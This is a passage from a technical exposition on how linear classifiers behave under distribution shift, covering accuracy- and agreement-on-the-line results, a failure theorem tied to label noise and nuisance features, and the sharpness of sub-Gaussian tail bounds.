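The numbers α, β and γ are fixed and positive. Δ is a single random draw, independent of the classifier and shared by the whole target population. The two class means move in opposite directions, so the shift depends on the label, unlike the shift in the stability theorem. It generally changes both the inputs and the relation between input and label.

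Under P, the margin y⟨w,x⟩ is normal with mean ⟨w,μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, so

acc_P(w) = Φ(⟨w,μ⟩/(σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Under Q, the same calculation with μ′ and γσ gives

acc_Q(w) = Φ((α/γ) · ⟨w,μ⟩/(σ‖w‖) + (β/(γσ)) · ⟨w,Δ⟩/‖w‖).

The probit transform Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so applying it to an accuracy recovers the number inside Φ. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. When both accuracies are transformed this way, the target accuracy is α/γ times the source accuracy plus a term that depends on Δ.

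That last term is the projection of a random unit vector on the fixed direction w/‖w‖, which exceeds z in size with probability at most 2 exp(−dz²/2). Setting this equal to η and solving for z completes the proof. With probability at least 1 − η,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_Q(w)) − (α/γ)Φ⁻¹(acc_P(w))| ≤ (β/(γσ))√(2 ln(2/η)/d).

If we plot target accuracy against source accuracy for many classifiers, both in probit units, the points should therefore lie near a line through the origin with slope α/γ. Replacing η with η/N is enough to cover N classifiers at once. The classical bounds limit only the gap between the two accuracies, but here we can predict the target accuracy even when it is much lower than the source accuracy.

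Miller and colleagues simulated the model with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ = 10^(−1.5) ≈ 0.032. For η = 0.05, the bound is 15.8 × √(7.38/100,000) ≈ 0.136 probit units. A classifier with 90% source accuracy has a probit accuracy of 1.28, so the line predicts 0.7 × 1.28 ≈ 0.90, or 81.5% target accuracy. A departure of up to 0.136 either way gives a range from 77.7% to 84.9%. With 1,000 features and the same σ, the bound would be ten times as large, and the range would run from about 32% to 99%.

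The d in the bound is the number of dimensions over which Δ is spread, and a classifier may use far fewer. In the simulation, some classifiers used only the first 50 features. The theorem covers them too, because a random direction in 100,000 dimensions has very little of its length in any 50 of them. Logistic and ridge regressions followed the predicted line, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which the theorem doesn't cover because they aren't linear.

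Miller and colleagues made Δ depend on w by pointing it against one of their classifiers, and a Δ of length 0.03 moved that classifier 0.47 probit units off the line. Dependence can also help a classifier. If it learns from extra data that resemble the target, its weights depend on Δ, and it can end up above the line. In the simulation, adding 50 or 100 such examples raised target accuracy and lowered source accuracy.

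If β = 0, the term with Δ disappears and the line is exact for every linear classifier. The same is true for normal inputs with any covariance matrix, as long as the shift only rescales the class means and the covariance, which is called a scale shift.

### Why plain noise can break the line

The simplest random shift adds independent normal noise of equal variance to every feature. The stability theorem covers it, and yet it can destroy the relation between the two accuracies. Suppose the inputs within a class have covariance matrix Σ, and the noise has variance τ² in each feature. The noise raises the variance of a classifier's score from wᵀΣw to wᵀΣw + τ²‖w‖², so it divides the probit accuracy by

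√(1 + τ²‖w‖²/(wᵀΣw)).

This factor is the same for all classifiers only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise, classifiers that rely on features with little natural variation lose more.

In the simulation that Miller and colleagues built to show this, 490 of 500 features have variance 1/2, the other ten have variance 1/200, and the noise has variance 1/8. A classifier that uses only the 490 high-variance features and one that uses only the ten low-variance features could both have 90% source accuracy. The noise would divide the first one's probit accuracy by √1.25 ≈ 1.12, which leaves 87% accuracy, and the second one's by √26 ≈ 5.1, which leaves 60%. The second classifier's inputs lie much closer to its decision boundary, even though its source accuracy is the same. Penalising large ‖w‖ during training helps here, and in the simulation the classifiers with the strongest such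 penalty did best on the target.

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by adding two kinds of noise to the test images at a similar overall strength. With isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, a line in probit units explained 44% of the variance in target accuracy across models (R² = 0.44). With noise that had the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Most of the models were neural networks, so this isn't a direct test of the theorem. It is still good evidence, because the fit became much closer when they changed the covariance of the noise, the one property that caused the poor fit according to the theory.

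### How often do real classifiers follow a line?

The same 2021 study evaluated more than 3,000 trained models on a range of shifts. The fits were often very close, even for simple methods such as logistic regression on pixels.

| Source and target | R² in probit units |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a new test set collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.995 |
| ImageNet photographs and a new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
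| Satellite images from 2002–2013 and from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with covariance-matched noise | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with isotropic noise | 0.44 |
| Tumour tissue from some hospitals and from another (Camelyon17) | 0.40 |

The most worrying case is Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images in which the target hospital stains and photographs its samples differently. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had out-of-distribution accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs left R² at 0.39, so random differences between runs don't explain this. When Miller and colleagues varied the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals, R² rose to 0.77, which points to the staining. A stain changes the colour of many pixels together, so there is little reason to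 expect it to behave like a random direction in a high-dimensional space. The test set may also contribute to the poor fit, since all the target images come from ten slides. On CIFAR-10, test sets made of altered copies of a few photographs also gave a poor fit.

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, later found that changing the models could repair both failures. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using unlabelled target inputs, for example by recomputing the averages and variances used to normalise its internal features. On Camelyon17, it raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97. For noisy CIFAR-10 images, they compared the source and target features entering the network's final linear layer. Before adaptation, the cosine similarity was 0.69 for the class means and 0.75 for the covariances. Afterwards it was 0.99 and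 0.97, so the shift had become almost a pure scale shift. The slope α/γ computed from those features was 0.75, and the measured slope was 0.76. Adapted weights depend on the target inputs, which violates the independence assumption, but that assumption isn't needed for an exact scale shift.

However, a good linear fit between source and target accuracy across benchmarks is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) studied spurious features, which predict the label in the source but not reliably in the target. They derived conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and showed that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed a line, so those benchmarks may not contain the harmful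 shifts. In the Gaussian model, training on P gives weight to a spurious feature because it helps predict the label there. If the feature's relation to the label then reverses, the change in μ is no longer independent of w. Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy labels and nuisance features can even make source and target accuracy negatively correlated.

Averages can also hide such failures inside a benchmark that appears to follow a line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the target sets of widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets, some containing more than half of the target examples, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Because the search looked for such subsets, it doesn't show how a typical subset behaves, but some are large enough that they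 are hard to dismiss as rare exceptions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a similar failure for accuracy on the worst-performing group when label proportions change differently across data sources. The size of the shift predicted that accuracy well, but in-distribution results did not. That comparison used only five training runs, so it is much weaker evidence.

### Agreement between classifiers

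*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to find the line relating neural networks' source and target accuracy, where one exists, without labelled examples from the target. The method uses the agreement of two classifiers, which is the proportion of inputs to which they give the same label and can be measured without true labels. Whenever accuracy followed a line, so did agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. One can therefore fit the line to the agreements of many pairs of models and use it to estimate each model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. When Kim and colleagues tried this on noisy CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by 12 percentage points for ordinary models, which don't follow a line there, and by 2.3 points after test-time adaptation.

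Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, showed when linear classifiers behave in the same way. For normal inputs, the agreement of two classifiers depends on their probit accuracies q₁ and q₂ and on the correlation ρ between their scores among inputs of the same class. A scale shift with slope m = α/γ multiplies q₁ and q₂ by m and leaves ρ unchanged. Accuracy then lies exactly on the line, but agreement lies near it only for some values of ρ.

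Suppose two classifiers have 84.1% accuracy (q₁ = q₂ = 1) and a shift with m = 0.5 lowers both accuracies to 69.1%. If ρ = 0, their mistakes are independent and agreement falls from 73.3% to 57.3%; on the line, it would fall to 62.2%. If ρ = 1, they are effectively the same classifier, so agreement stays at 100%. At ρ ≈ 0.27, agreement falls from 76.9% to 64.3%, which is on the line. In a numerical search, Baek and colleagues found that the range of suitable correlations narrows and moves towards zero as the shift gets larger.

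To see why trained classifiers might fall in this range, they modelled training as a path from a random starting direction ε to the best possible classifier w*. A partly trained classifier is w = aw* + bε, where ε is a random unit vector at right angles to the unit vector w*, and a² + b² = 1. If the noise is isotropic, the correlation between two such classifiers is

ρ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂⟨ε₁,ε₂⟩.

The first term equals q₁q₂/q*², where q* is the probit accuracy of w*. The second is small because two random directions in many dimensions are almost at right angles. This is the same inequality on the sphere that Miller and colleagues used, except that the randomness is now in the weights instead of the shift. With probability at least 1 − η,

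|⟨ε₁,ε₂⟩| ≤ √(2 ln(2/η)/(d−1)).

In the example, suppose the best classifier has 97.7% accuracy, so q* = 2. The expected correlation is then 1/4, close to the 0.27 at which agreement falls on the line. With 500 features, the actual correlation is within 0.09 of 1/4 with probability at least 95%. If the best classifier were much less accurate, two classifiers with 84.1% accuracy would have to be more highly correlated, and their agreement would no longer fall on the line. In simulations, logistic regressions trained by gradient descent had correlations similar to those of the model. Both kinds of classifier followed the line for moderate shifts, but the theory fails for very large ones, such as m = 0.2.

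It also fails when most of the variation in the inputs lies in a few directions. Baek and colleagues simulated 500 features whose variances fall off as 1/k², so the first feature has 61% of the total variance. The correlation between two classifiers then depends mainly on a few weights, so there is little averaging and ρ varies widely from pair to pair.

Experiments with linear classifiers on the features of CLIP, a pretrained image model, showed the same pattern. Six of 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images produced clearly weaker fits for agreement than for accuracy. With Gaussian noise, for example, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement, while with fog both were 0.99. In those six cases, the feature variances fell off faster from one direction to the next.

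For anyone who wants to rely on agreement, the dangerous error would be the opposite one, in which agreement follows a line and accuracy doesn't. Baek and colleagues proved a partial guarantee against it. Suppose the collection includes w*, and the classifier furthest from the accuracy line has probit accuracy q and falls below the line by a distance D. Then for some pair of classifiers, the errors in accuracy alone push agreement off the line by at least

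D · (2Φ(m√(q*² − q²)) − 1).

With m = 0.8, q* = 2 and q = 1, this is 83% of D. The guarantee is partial because the scale shift itself and changes in the covariance also affect the agreement, and the theorem doesn't rule out that these two effects cancel the first one.

### Comparing classifiers with a reference from the target

The results so far assume a random direction instead of using knowledge of the target. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) derived a formula that does not need this assumption but does need labelled target data. They studied linear probes, which are linear classifiers that detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's internal activations. Their measure compares a probe trained on one dataset with a reference probe trained on the target. It is the cosine similarity of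 the two weight vectors, weighted by the covariance of the target inputs, and it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those inputs.

Let s be the distance between a probe's average scores for the two classes in the target, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each are normal, a random positive example outscores a random negative one with probability Φ(s/√2). This probability is the AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks examples, regardless of the threshold. If the reference is the best possible linear probe and separates the classes very well, its correlation with the probe is close to s/√(4+s²). The correlation and the AUROC level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. At s = 1 the correlation is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76,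 and at s = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. The tangent at s = 0 would give AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.90 at the same correlations.

On 24 datasets and three language models, R² for this relation was above 0.93 in every condition tested. Ordinary cosine similarity, which ignores how the inputs vary, did much worse, with an R² as low as 0.06. R² for the relation fell from 0.98 to 0.79 when Ying and colleagues used a cruder reference, the difference between the two class averages. In simulations, the relation also weakened when the classes were very unequal in size or hard to separate. The theory doesn't cover scores with heavy tails. Applying it still requires labels, and anyone with enough labelled target data to train the reference could measure the original probe's AUROC directly.

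## When does the same inequality prove that a predictor will fail?

The stability theorem applies only if the remaining margin r + y⟨w,ν⟩ is positive, meaning that the mean shift alone would not change the input's label. If the remaining margin is negative, say −g, the mean shift flips the label. The input then keeps its label only if the shift's fluctuation around its mean raises the margin by more than g. The Chernoff bound that proved stability limits the probability of this to exp(−g²/(2σ²‖w‖²)), so the predictor fails with probability at least 1 − exp(−g²/(2σ²‖w‖²)).

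Sanyal and colleagues built a theorem on this observation. It gives conditions on the weights and the shift under which a linear classifier almost certainly changes its prediction. They used it to explain why predictors trained on noisy labels can get worse on the target as they improve on the source.

### The conditions and the proof

They divide the features into nuisance features, such as lamp brightness in the tomato grader, and signal features, such as redness and softness, which determine the label. The shift changes only the nuisance features, each independently and with variance proxy σ². Let k be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weight, and let w_N be the vector of those k weights. The theorem has three conditions:

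- Every weight in w_N is between τ and M in size, where τ is positive.
- The mean of the shift lowers the score by at least a‖w_N‖₁, where a is positive.
- No score is above C, and C is less than kτa.

The number a measures how strongly the mean of the shift is aligned against the weights. If the mean moves every nuisance feature by ε against the sign of its weight, then a = ε, the largest value possible for shifts of that size. If it moves some features against the signs of their weights and others with them, the contributions partly cancel and a is smaller. For the new lamp, which moved a feature with weight −1 by +1, k and a are both 1.

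Under these conditions, an input with a positive score loses its +1 label with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τa − C/k)²/(2σ²M²).

The proof has four steps:

1. The shift leaves the signal features alone, so the new score is ⟨w,x⟩ + ⟨w_N,ν⟩ + ⟨w_N,δ−ν⟩, counting only the nuisance coordinates of ν and δ. The label survives only if the fluctuation, which is the last term, exceeds −⟨w_N,ν⟩ − ⟨w,x⟩.
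2. By the second condition, −⟨w_N,ν⟩ is at least a‖w_N‖₁. Each of the k weights is at least τ in size, so this is at least kτa. The score is at most C, so the fluctuation must exceed kτa − C, which is positive.
3. By the sum rule, the fluctuation has variance proxy σ²‖w_N‖². Each weight is at most M in size, so this is at most σ²kM².
4. The Chernoff bound limits the probability of survival to exp(−(kτa − C)²/(2σ²kM²)). Taking a factor of k out of the bracket turns the exponent into −Γ.

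Two intermediate lines of the proof in the 2024 preprint drop factors, though the final exponent is correct. One line omits the 1/2 in front of the variance term, and the other gives the best λ as (kτa − C)/(σ²M²) instead of (kτa − C)/(kσ²M²).

The third condition is stricter than it needs to be. It limits the scores of the whole population, which excludes normally distributed inputs because they have no largest score. But the proof applies to each input separately, so C can be the score of that input.

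### A worked example

Suppose a predictor has 50 nuisance features whose weights have magnitudes between 0.05 and 0.1. The shift moves each feature by 0.25 on average against the sign of its weight, with a variance proxy of 0.001. Then kτa = 50 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the average shift lowers every score by at least 0.625.

For an input with a score of 0.4, Γ is about 50.6, so the probability that the label stays the same is at most about 10⁻²². For an input with a score of 0.6, Γ is about 0.63, so the guaranteed flip probability drops to 0.46, and it reaches zero at a score of 0.625.

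The value 0.46 is pessimistic because Γ combines two worst cases that can't occur together. It uses τ for the displacement, as if every weight were as small as possible, and M for the fluctuation, as if every weight were as large as possible. If we use the actual ‖w_N‖₁ and ‖w_N‖ instead, the guarantee is weakest, among all weights the conditions allow, when every weight is 0.05 in size. Even then, the flip probability is at least 92%.

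The number of nuisance features, k, matters more than any other quantity in the example, because the displacement grows in proportion to k while the fluctuation grows only as √k. Increasing k from 50 to 100 raises Γ from 0.63 to 211 for the input with a score of 0.6.

### Counting the flips in a population

A shift that lowers every score can harm only inputs that the classifier labels +1. To cover both classes, Sanyal and colleagues consider a mixture. With probability c₊ the shift comes from a component that lowers scores, with alignment a₊, and with probability c₋ it comes from a component that raises them, with alignment a₋. Their Corollary 2 then uses ρ, the larger of two proportions: inputs with positive scores of at most kτa₊/2, and inputs with negative scores of at most kτa₋/2 in size. In the preprint, the proportion of predictions that change is at least

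ρ[c₊(1 − exp(−kτ²a₊²/(8σ²M²))) + c₋(1 − exp(−kτ²a₋²/(8σ²M²)))].

The corollary can't be right in general. Suppose there are 50 nuisance weights of size 0.05, with a mean shift of 0.25 per feature and σ² = 0.001, as before, and the two components are equally likely. Suppose also that 80% of inputs have a score of 0.3 and 20% have a score of −0.3. Both scores are within the limit of 0.3125, so ρ = 0.8. The exponentials are negligible, so the corollary implies that at least 80% of predictions change. But the first component moves a score of 0.3 to about −0.325, while the second moves it to about 0.925 and leaves the label unchanged. Negative scores change sign only under the second component, so half of all predictions change.

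The error is in a step of the proof that applies the theorem to positively scored inputs under both components, although the second component raises their scores. The repair is to pair each component only with the class it harms. If p₊ and p₋ are the proportions of inputs with small positive and small negative scores, the proportion of changed predictions is at least

c₊p₊(1 − exp(−kτ²a₊²/(8σ²M²))) + c₋p₋(1 − exp(−kτ²a₋²/(8σ²M²))).

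In the example this gives 50%, the true value. If the shift depends on the label, so that every input receives the component that harms it, the factors c₊ and c₋ disappear.

Predictions can also change without increasing the error, as when the new lamp flipped the predicted labels of two tomatoes but left the accuracy the same. Since the shift leaves the true labels unchanged, the target error is at least the proportion of changed predictions minus the source error. For an accurate classifier, this lower bound is close to the proportion of changed predictions. But if a classifier is wrong on 30% of the source, a guarantee that 30% of predictions change only shows that the target error is at least zero.

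The preprint also wrongly treats 1 − ρ as an upper bound on the source error, which would connect a high risk on the target to a low error on the source. The bound can fail because ρ depends only on the scores and not on the true labels. Reversing all the weights of a good classifier can leave ρ the same and make nearly every prediction wrong. Both problems disappear if p₊ and p₋ count only inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The source error is then at most 1 − p₊ − p₋, and the repaired formula is a lower bound on the target error itself.

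### How noisy labels create nuisance weights

A predictor that gave no weight to nuisance features would not fail in this way. Training on clean labels can get close to such a predictor, but training on wrong labels often can't, because the signal features indicate the right label. A predictor that interpolates the data, meaning that it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, must therefore use other features.

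To see how large the effect can be, suppose there are 100 training examples, 20 of them with the wrong label. One signal feature equals the true label, +1 or −1, and has a weight of 1. There are also 10,000 nuisance features, each an independent standard normal variable. For the 80 correctly labelled examples, the signal feature already produces the required score. For each of the other 20, the nuisance features must contribute −2 times the true label.

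The weights can easily be made to fit the mislabelled examples because there are so many more features than examples. The nuisance parts of any two examples are almost at right angles, so adding a small multiple of each mislabelled example's nuisance features to the weights corrects that example while barely affecting the others. The shortest weights that achieve this have a Euclidean length of about 0.09, and their absolute values sum to about 7.1.

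On fresh inputs from the source, these weights add noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 to a score of +1 or −1, so accuracy is practically 100%. But shifting each nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.25 × 7.1 ≈ 1.8, enough to flip the prediction for every input labelled +1. If each feature moves by 0.25 in a random direction instead, the score typically changes by about 0.02.

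With more data, the aligned shift lowers the score more if the proportion of wrong labels stays the same. The sum of the absolute values of the nuisance weights grows as the square root of the number of wrong labels, so with 400 examples instead of 100, the shift lowers the score by about 3.6.

Proposition 3 of Sanyal and colleagues is a formal result of this kind about the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that reproduces all the training targets. Each target is the value of a single signal feature multiplied by a random sign that acts as label noise. If the shortest nuisance weights that would produce these signs without the signal feature are usually longer than some L, then with high probability the length of the interpolator's nuisance weights is at least a constant multiple of L.

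The proposition applies equally to noisy and clean labels, although the preprint contrasts noisy labels, for which L can be large, with clean ones, for which L must be small. The nuisance features are independent normal variables, whose joint distribution is the same in every direction, so the length of the weights needed to produce ξ depends only on the length of ξ. That length is √n whether ξ is a list of n random signs or a list of n ones, which represents clean labels.

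A minimum-norm interpolator tends to shrink the signal weight and put some weight on nuisance features even when the labels are clean, because using many features to fit the labels keeps the norm of the weight vector small. The calculation above avoids this by fixing the signal weight at 1, and it is a better guide to what label noise adds. Experiments provide stronger evidence for the mechanism.

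### What the experiments found

In their simulation, Sanyal and colleagues used 300 features, one with an imperfect signal and 299 with pure noise, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They trained logistic regressions with a penalty on ‖w‖₁, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. As the training set grew, the non-zero nuisance weights became more numerous and larger on average, and they increased faster with more label noise. Accuracy rose on fresh source data but fell on the target, whereas with clean labels both rose. A stronger penalty improved accuracy on both the source and the target, but at every strength they tried, predictors trained on more of the noisy data still did worse on the target.

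The target shift depended on the trained weights. After each model was trained, the mean shift of each nuisance feature was set to −0.25 times the sign of its weight, with a variance of 0.001 around that mean. This is essentially the worst-case shift of size 0.25 with a little noise added. For 50 equal weights, the standard deviation of the change in score is less than 2% of its mean.

The low noise also explains why, in one of their checks, the target error almost equalled the proportion of positively classified inputs whose scores were below roughly a‖w_N‖₁. The shift lowers every score by nearly the same amount, so an input's classification flips almost exactly when its score is below that amount. The agreement confirms the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that real shifts behave this way.

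They also varied the direction of the mean shift. With noisy labels, source and target accuracy were negatively correlated when the angle between the mean and −w, the exact opposite of the weight direction, was below 45°. The correlation became positive as the angle approached 90°. With clean labels, it was positive at every angle. Negative correlation therefore doesn't require the mean to point exactly along −w, but in 299 dimensions, a direction chosen independently of the weights falls within 45° of −w with probability below 10⁻³².

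Two further experiments trained neural networks on images, with shifts that didn't depend on the trained weights. The first used Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5 and each digit's colour is related to the label. Colour matched the label for 35% of the examples in one training set, 70% in the other and 10% in the test data. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise and trained networks of various widths until the networks made no training errors. Networks that did better on the training distribution tended to do worse on the test data.

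The second experiment used satellite images from the Functional Map of the World, with older images as the source and newer ones as the target. Miller and colleagues had found a nearly perfect linear relationship between source and target accuracy on this collection with the original labels. In the new experiment, label noise affected images with a probability of 0.5, and 90% of the training images followed an artificial pairing between the region of the world and the type of building or site. Across nearly 400 fine-tuned networks, the correlation between the two accuracies was negative. With the label noise but without the pairing, it was almost zero.

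That last comparison deserves more attention than the headline result. In both image experiments with a negative correlation, the training data contained a spurious feature (colour or region) that was related to the label, so it wasn't a nuisance feature by the strict definition. On the satellite images, noise alone removed the linear trend but did not reverse it.

### Where could the alignment come from?

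The theorem requires the predictor's nuisance weights to be large in total and the mean of the shift to oppose them. Label noise can make the weights large, but it doesn't make the shift oppose them. The signs of the weights that memorise wrong labels depend on which examples were mislabelled and on the random values of their nuisance features. A new camera or a new season is unrelated to both, so its effects through these weights should largely cancel. In the calculation with 10,000 nuisance features, a shift with independent signs moved the score about 80 times less than an aligned one.

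An adversary who knows the weights can align the shift with them. A spurious feature can also produce this alignment if its relation to the label reverses in the target distribution, because the predictor learned the feature's weight from that relation. The results on satellite images fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment did not measure the alignment.

Memorisation can make a predictor more dependent on spurious features. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a setting with a core feature that predicts the label for all examples and a spurious feature that predicts it only for the majority. Standard training relies on the spurious feature first. If the examples have no features of their own, training can fit the minority only by moving weight to the core feature, and the predictor then generalises well to both groups. If each example does have its own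 features, training can fit the minority by memorising it, without further reducing the predictor's reliance on the spurious feature. This can happen even when every label is correct, so cleaning the labels would not always remove the problem.

Evidence from medical images suggests that harmful alignment, or something with the same effect, occurs without anyone constructing it. To find hidden failures in benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues took 1,800 networks trained to detect abnormalities in four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over the whole target set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the set. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

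A search over so many images could produce such a subset by chance, but two checks make that unlikely. Salaudeen and colleagues evaluated the subset on models that they hadn't used to choose it. They also found that the correlation was near zero on the images most often misclassified, so picking difficult or mislabelled images would not have produced a negative one. But the subsets varied widely in size between benchmarks. On PACS, whose target set consists of sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

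In their audit of benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to test for the problem directly look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a spurious relation. Data from such interventions would test the failure theorem more fairly than a shift computed from the weights, because the alignment between the shift and the weights would be observed rather than assumed.

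### One predictor, stable and unstable

The failure theorem is consistent with the stability theorem. In the example below, a predictor has 50 nuisance weights of size 0.05 and gives a score of 0.4 to an input with label +1. Each nuisance feature has an average shift of size 0.25, plus independent noise with variance proxy 0.001. The rows differ only in the signs of the 50 average shifts.

| Signs of the average shifts | Average new score | Consequence for the label |
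|---|---|---|
| All opposite to the weights | −0.225 | survives with probability below 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Chosen by independent coin tosses | 0.4 | flips with probability at most 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All the same as the weights | 1.025 | practically never flips |

In the second row, the coin tosses are part of the randomness. They raise the variance proxy of each feature from 0.001 to 0.0635, and the stability theorem then applies with a mean of zero. After the tosses, the average shifts are fixed, and a few unlucky outcomes satisfy the conditions of the failure theorem. The average new score falls to zero or below only if the shifts oppose at least 41 of the 50 weights, which has a probability of about 3 in a million.

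The predictor fails with much less opposition on inputs with smaller margins. If the score is 0.1 instead of 0.4, opposing 29 of the 50 weights is enough, which happens about 16% of the time with independent coin tosses.

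## How sharp are the bounds, and which variance proxy should be used?

The tail bound exp(−t²/(2σ²)) can overstate a flip probability for two unrelated reasons. First, the Chernoff argument is loose even when σ² is the smallest valid variance proxy. This typically makes the bound about ten times too large, which barely changes the margin an input needs. Second, the σ² used may be larger than necessary, and a poor choice can give a bound near one half when the true probability is below one in a million.

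### What the Chernoff argument loses

For a normal variable, the smallest variance proxy equals the variance, so any looseness in the bound must come from the argument used to derive it. The probability that the variable is at least three standard deviations above its mean is 0.00135. The bound is exp(−4.5) = 0.0111, about eight times as high.

To see where the factor comes from, take a standard normal X with density φ and substitute x = t + g in the integral for P(X ≥ t). Since φ(t+g) = φ(g) exp(−tg − t²/2), the probability is

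P(X ≥ t) = exp(−t²/2) · ∫ φ(g) exp(−tg) dg, with g running from 0 to infinity.

The Chernoff bound amounts to replacing the integral with 1. The integral is below 1/2 because it covers only half of the bell curve and the factor exp(−tg) shrinks it further. For large t it is close to 1/(t√(2π)). This is the missing polynomial factor, which shrinks like a power of t while the main term shrinks exponentially. *The sharp one-dimensional convex sub-Gaussian comparison constant* (Davis and Power, 2026) uses a classical inequality that puts the integral above 1/((t + 1/t)√(2π)). Combined with the upper limit 1/(t√(2π)), this means the probability at t = 3 is between 0.00133 and 0.00148.

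The Chernoff bound's looseness matters less for calculating how much margin an input needs. For a failure probability of 1%, the bound requires a margin of 3.03 standard deviations, whereas a normal shift requires 2.33. For one in a million, the margins are 5.26 and 4.75. Anyone who knows the shift is normal can use the exact probability, but the bound needs only the subgaussian assumption, which covers many other distributions.

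### Cramér's theorem

For other distributions, there is a further loss in replacing the true MGF with the normal one. Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the MGF of X − E[X], and let t be a deviation that X can exceed. Without the replacement, the Chernoff argument shows that the average of n independent copies of X exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−nI(t)), where

I(t) = the maximum of λt − ψ(λ) over λ ≥ 0.

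This exponent is exact. By Cramér's theorem, −(1/n) ln P tends to I(t) as n grows, so no bound of the form exp(−nc) with c > I(t) can hold for all n.

The proof reweights the distribution of each copy by exp(λx), using the λ that attains the maximum, which raises the mean of each copy by t. The average of the reweighted copies then has a probability close to one half of landing just above the threshold. Undoing the reweighting multiplies this probability by exp(−nI(t)) and by a correction that is negligible in the exponent.

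The earlier example of 200 coin tosses shows the size of each loss. The probability that at least three quarters of the tosses land heads is about 4.2 × 10⁻¹³. With the fair coin's proxy of 1, the bound is exp(−200/8), or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Using the coin's full MGF raises the exponent per toss from 0.125 to I(0.5) = 0.1308, which lowers the bound to 4.3 × 10⁻¹². This is still about ten times the true probability because of the polynomial factor, which grows only like √n.

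A linear score with equal weights and independent, identically distributed shifts is a sum of this kind. If the weights differ, the bound still holds with the sum of ψ(λwᵢ) over the features in place of nψ(λ), but the exponent need not be exact when a few weights dominate.

### Rare faults and three candidates for σ²

The variance proxy loosens the bound only a little for a fair coin, but far more for a disturbance that is usually absent. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 features, each with weight 1, and dust lowers each feature by 1 with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others. An input with label +1 has a margin of 30. Dust lowers the score by 10 on average, leaving a margin of 20, and the predicted label flips if dust hits at least 30 features.

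The presence of dust on one feature is a 0/1 variable with variance p(1−p) = 0.0099. Hoeffding's lemma, which uses only the range, gives it a proxy of 0.25. The optimal variance proxy, meaning the smallest valid one, is

(1 − 2p)/(2 ln((1−p)/p)) ≈ 0.107.

This formula follows from a 1998 inequality of Kearns and Saul, which is the starting point of *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (Atouani, Marchal and Arbel, 2025). The table shows what each number implies for the flip probability, exp(−20²/(2 × 1,000 × σ²)).

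| Method | σ² per feature | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's lemma | 0.25 | at most 0.45 |
| Optimal proxy | 0.107 | at most 0.15 |
| Bernstein's inequality | – | at most 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chernoff bound with the full MGF | – | at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exact calculation | – | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Variance used as if it were a proxy | 0.0099 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ (false) |

In the last row, the variance is not a valid proxy, and using it would understate the risk by a factor of more than 100. The optimal proxy gives a true bound, but the bound is too weak to be much use.

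This is because a proxy has to work for every λ at once. At λ = 2 ln((1−p)/p), which is 9.2 for this dust, the MGF equals exp(λ²σ²/2) with σ² = 0.107, so no smaller proxy is possible. But the Chernoff bound for 30 dusty features uses λ = 1.1, where a σ² of 0.015 would be enough. Adding more features doesn't make the proxy any tighter, because the logarithm of the MGF of a sum of N independent copies is Nψ(λ), so the smallest proxy of the sum is exactly N times that of one copy. The number of dusty features is close to normal near its mean, with a variance of 9.9, but its smallest proxy is 107.

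Bernstein's inequality avoids most of this loss and uses only two facts about the shift, the variance V of the sum and a bound b on how far any term can exceed its mean. The probability that the sum exceeds its mean by t or more is then at most exp(−t²/(2(V + bt/3))). The variance dominates the denominator when t is small, but the bt/3 term takes over as t grows. Bernstein's inequality is a better default than any variance proxy for rare, large faults.

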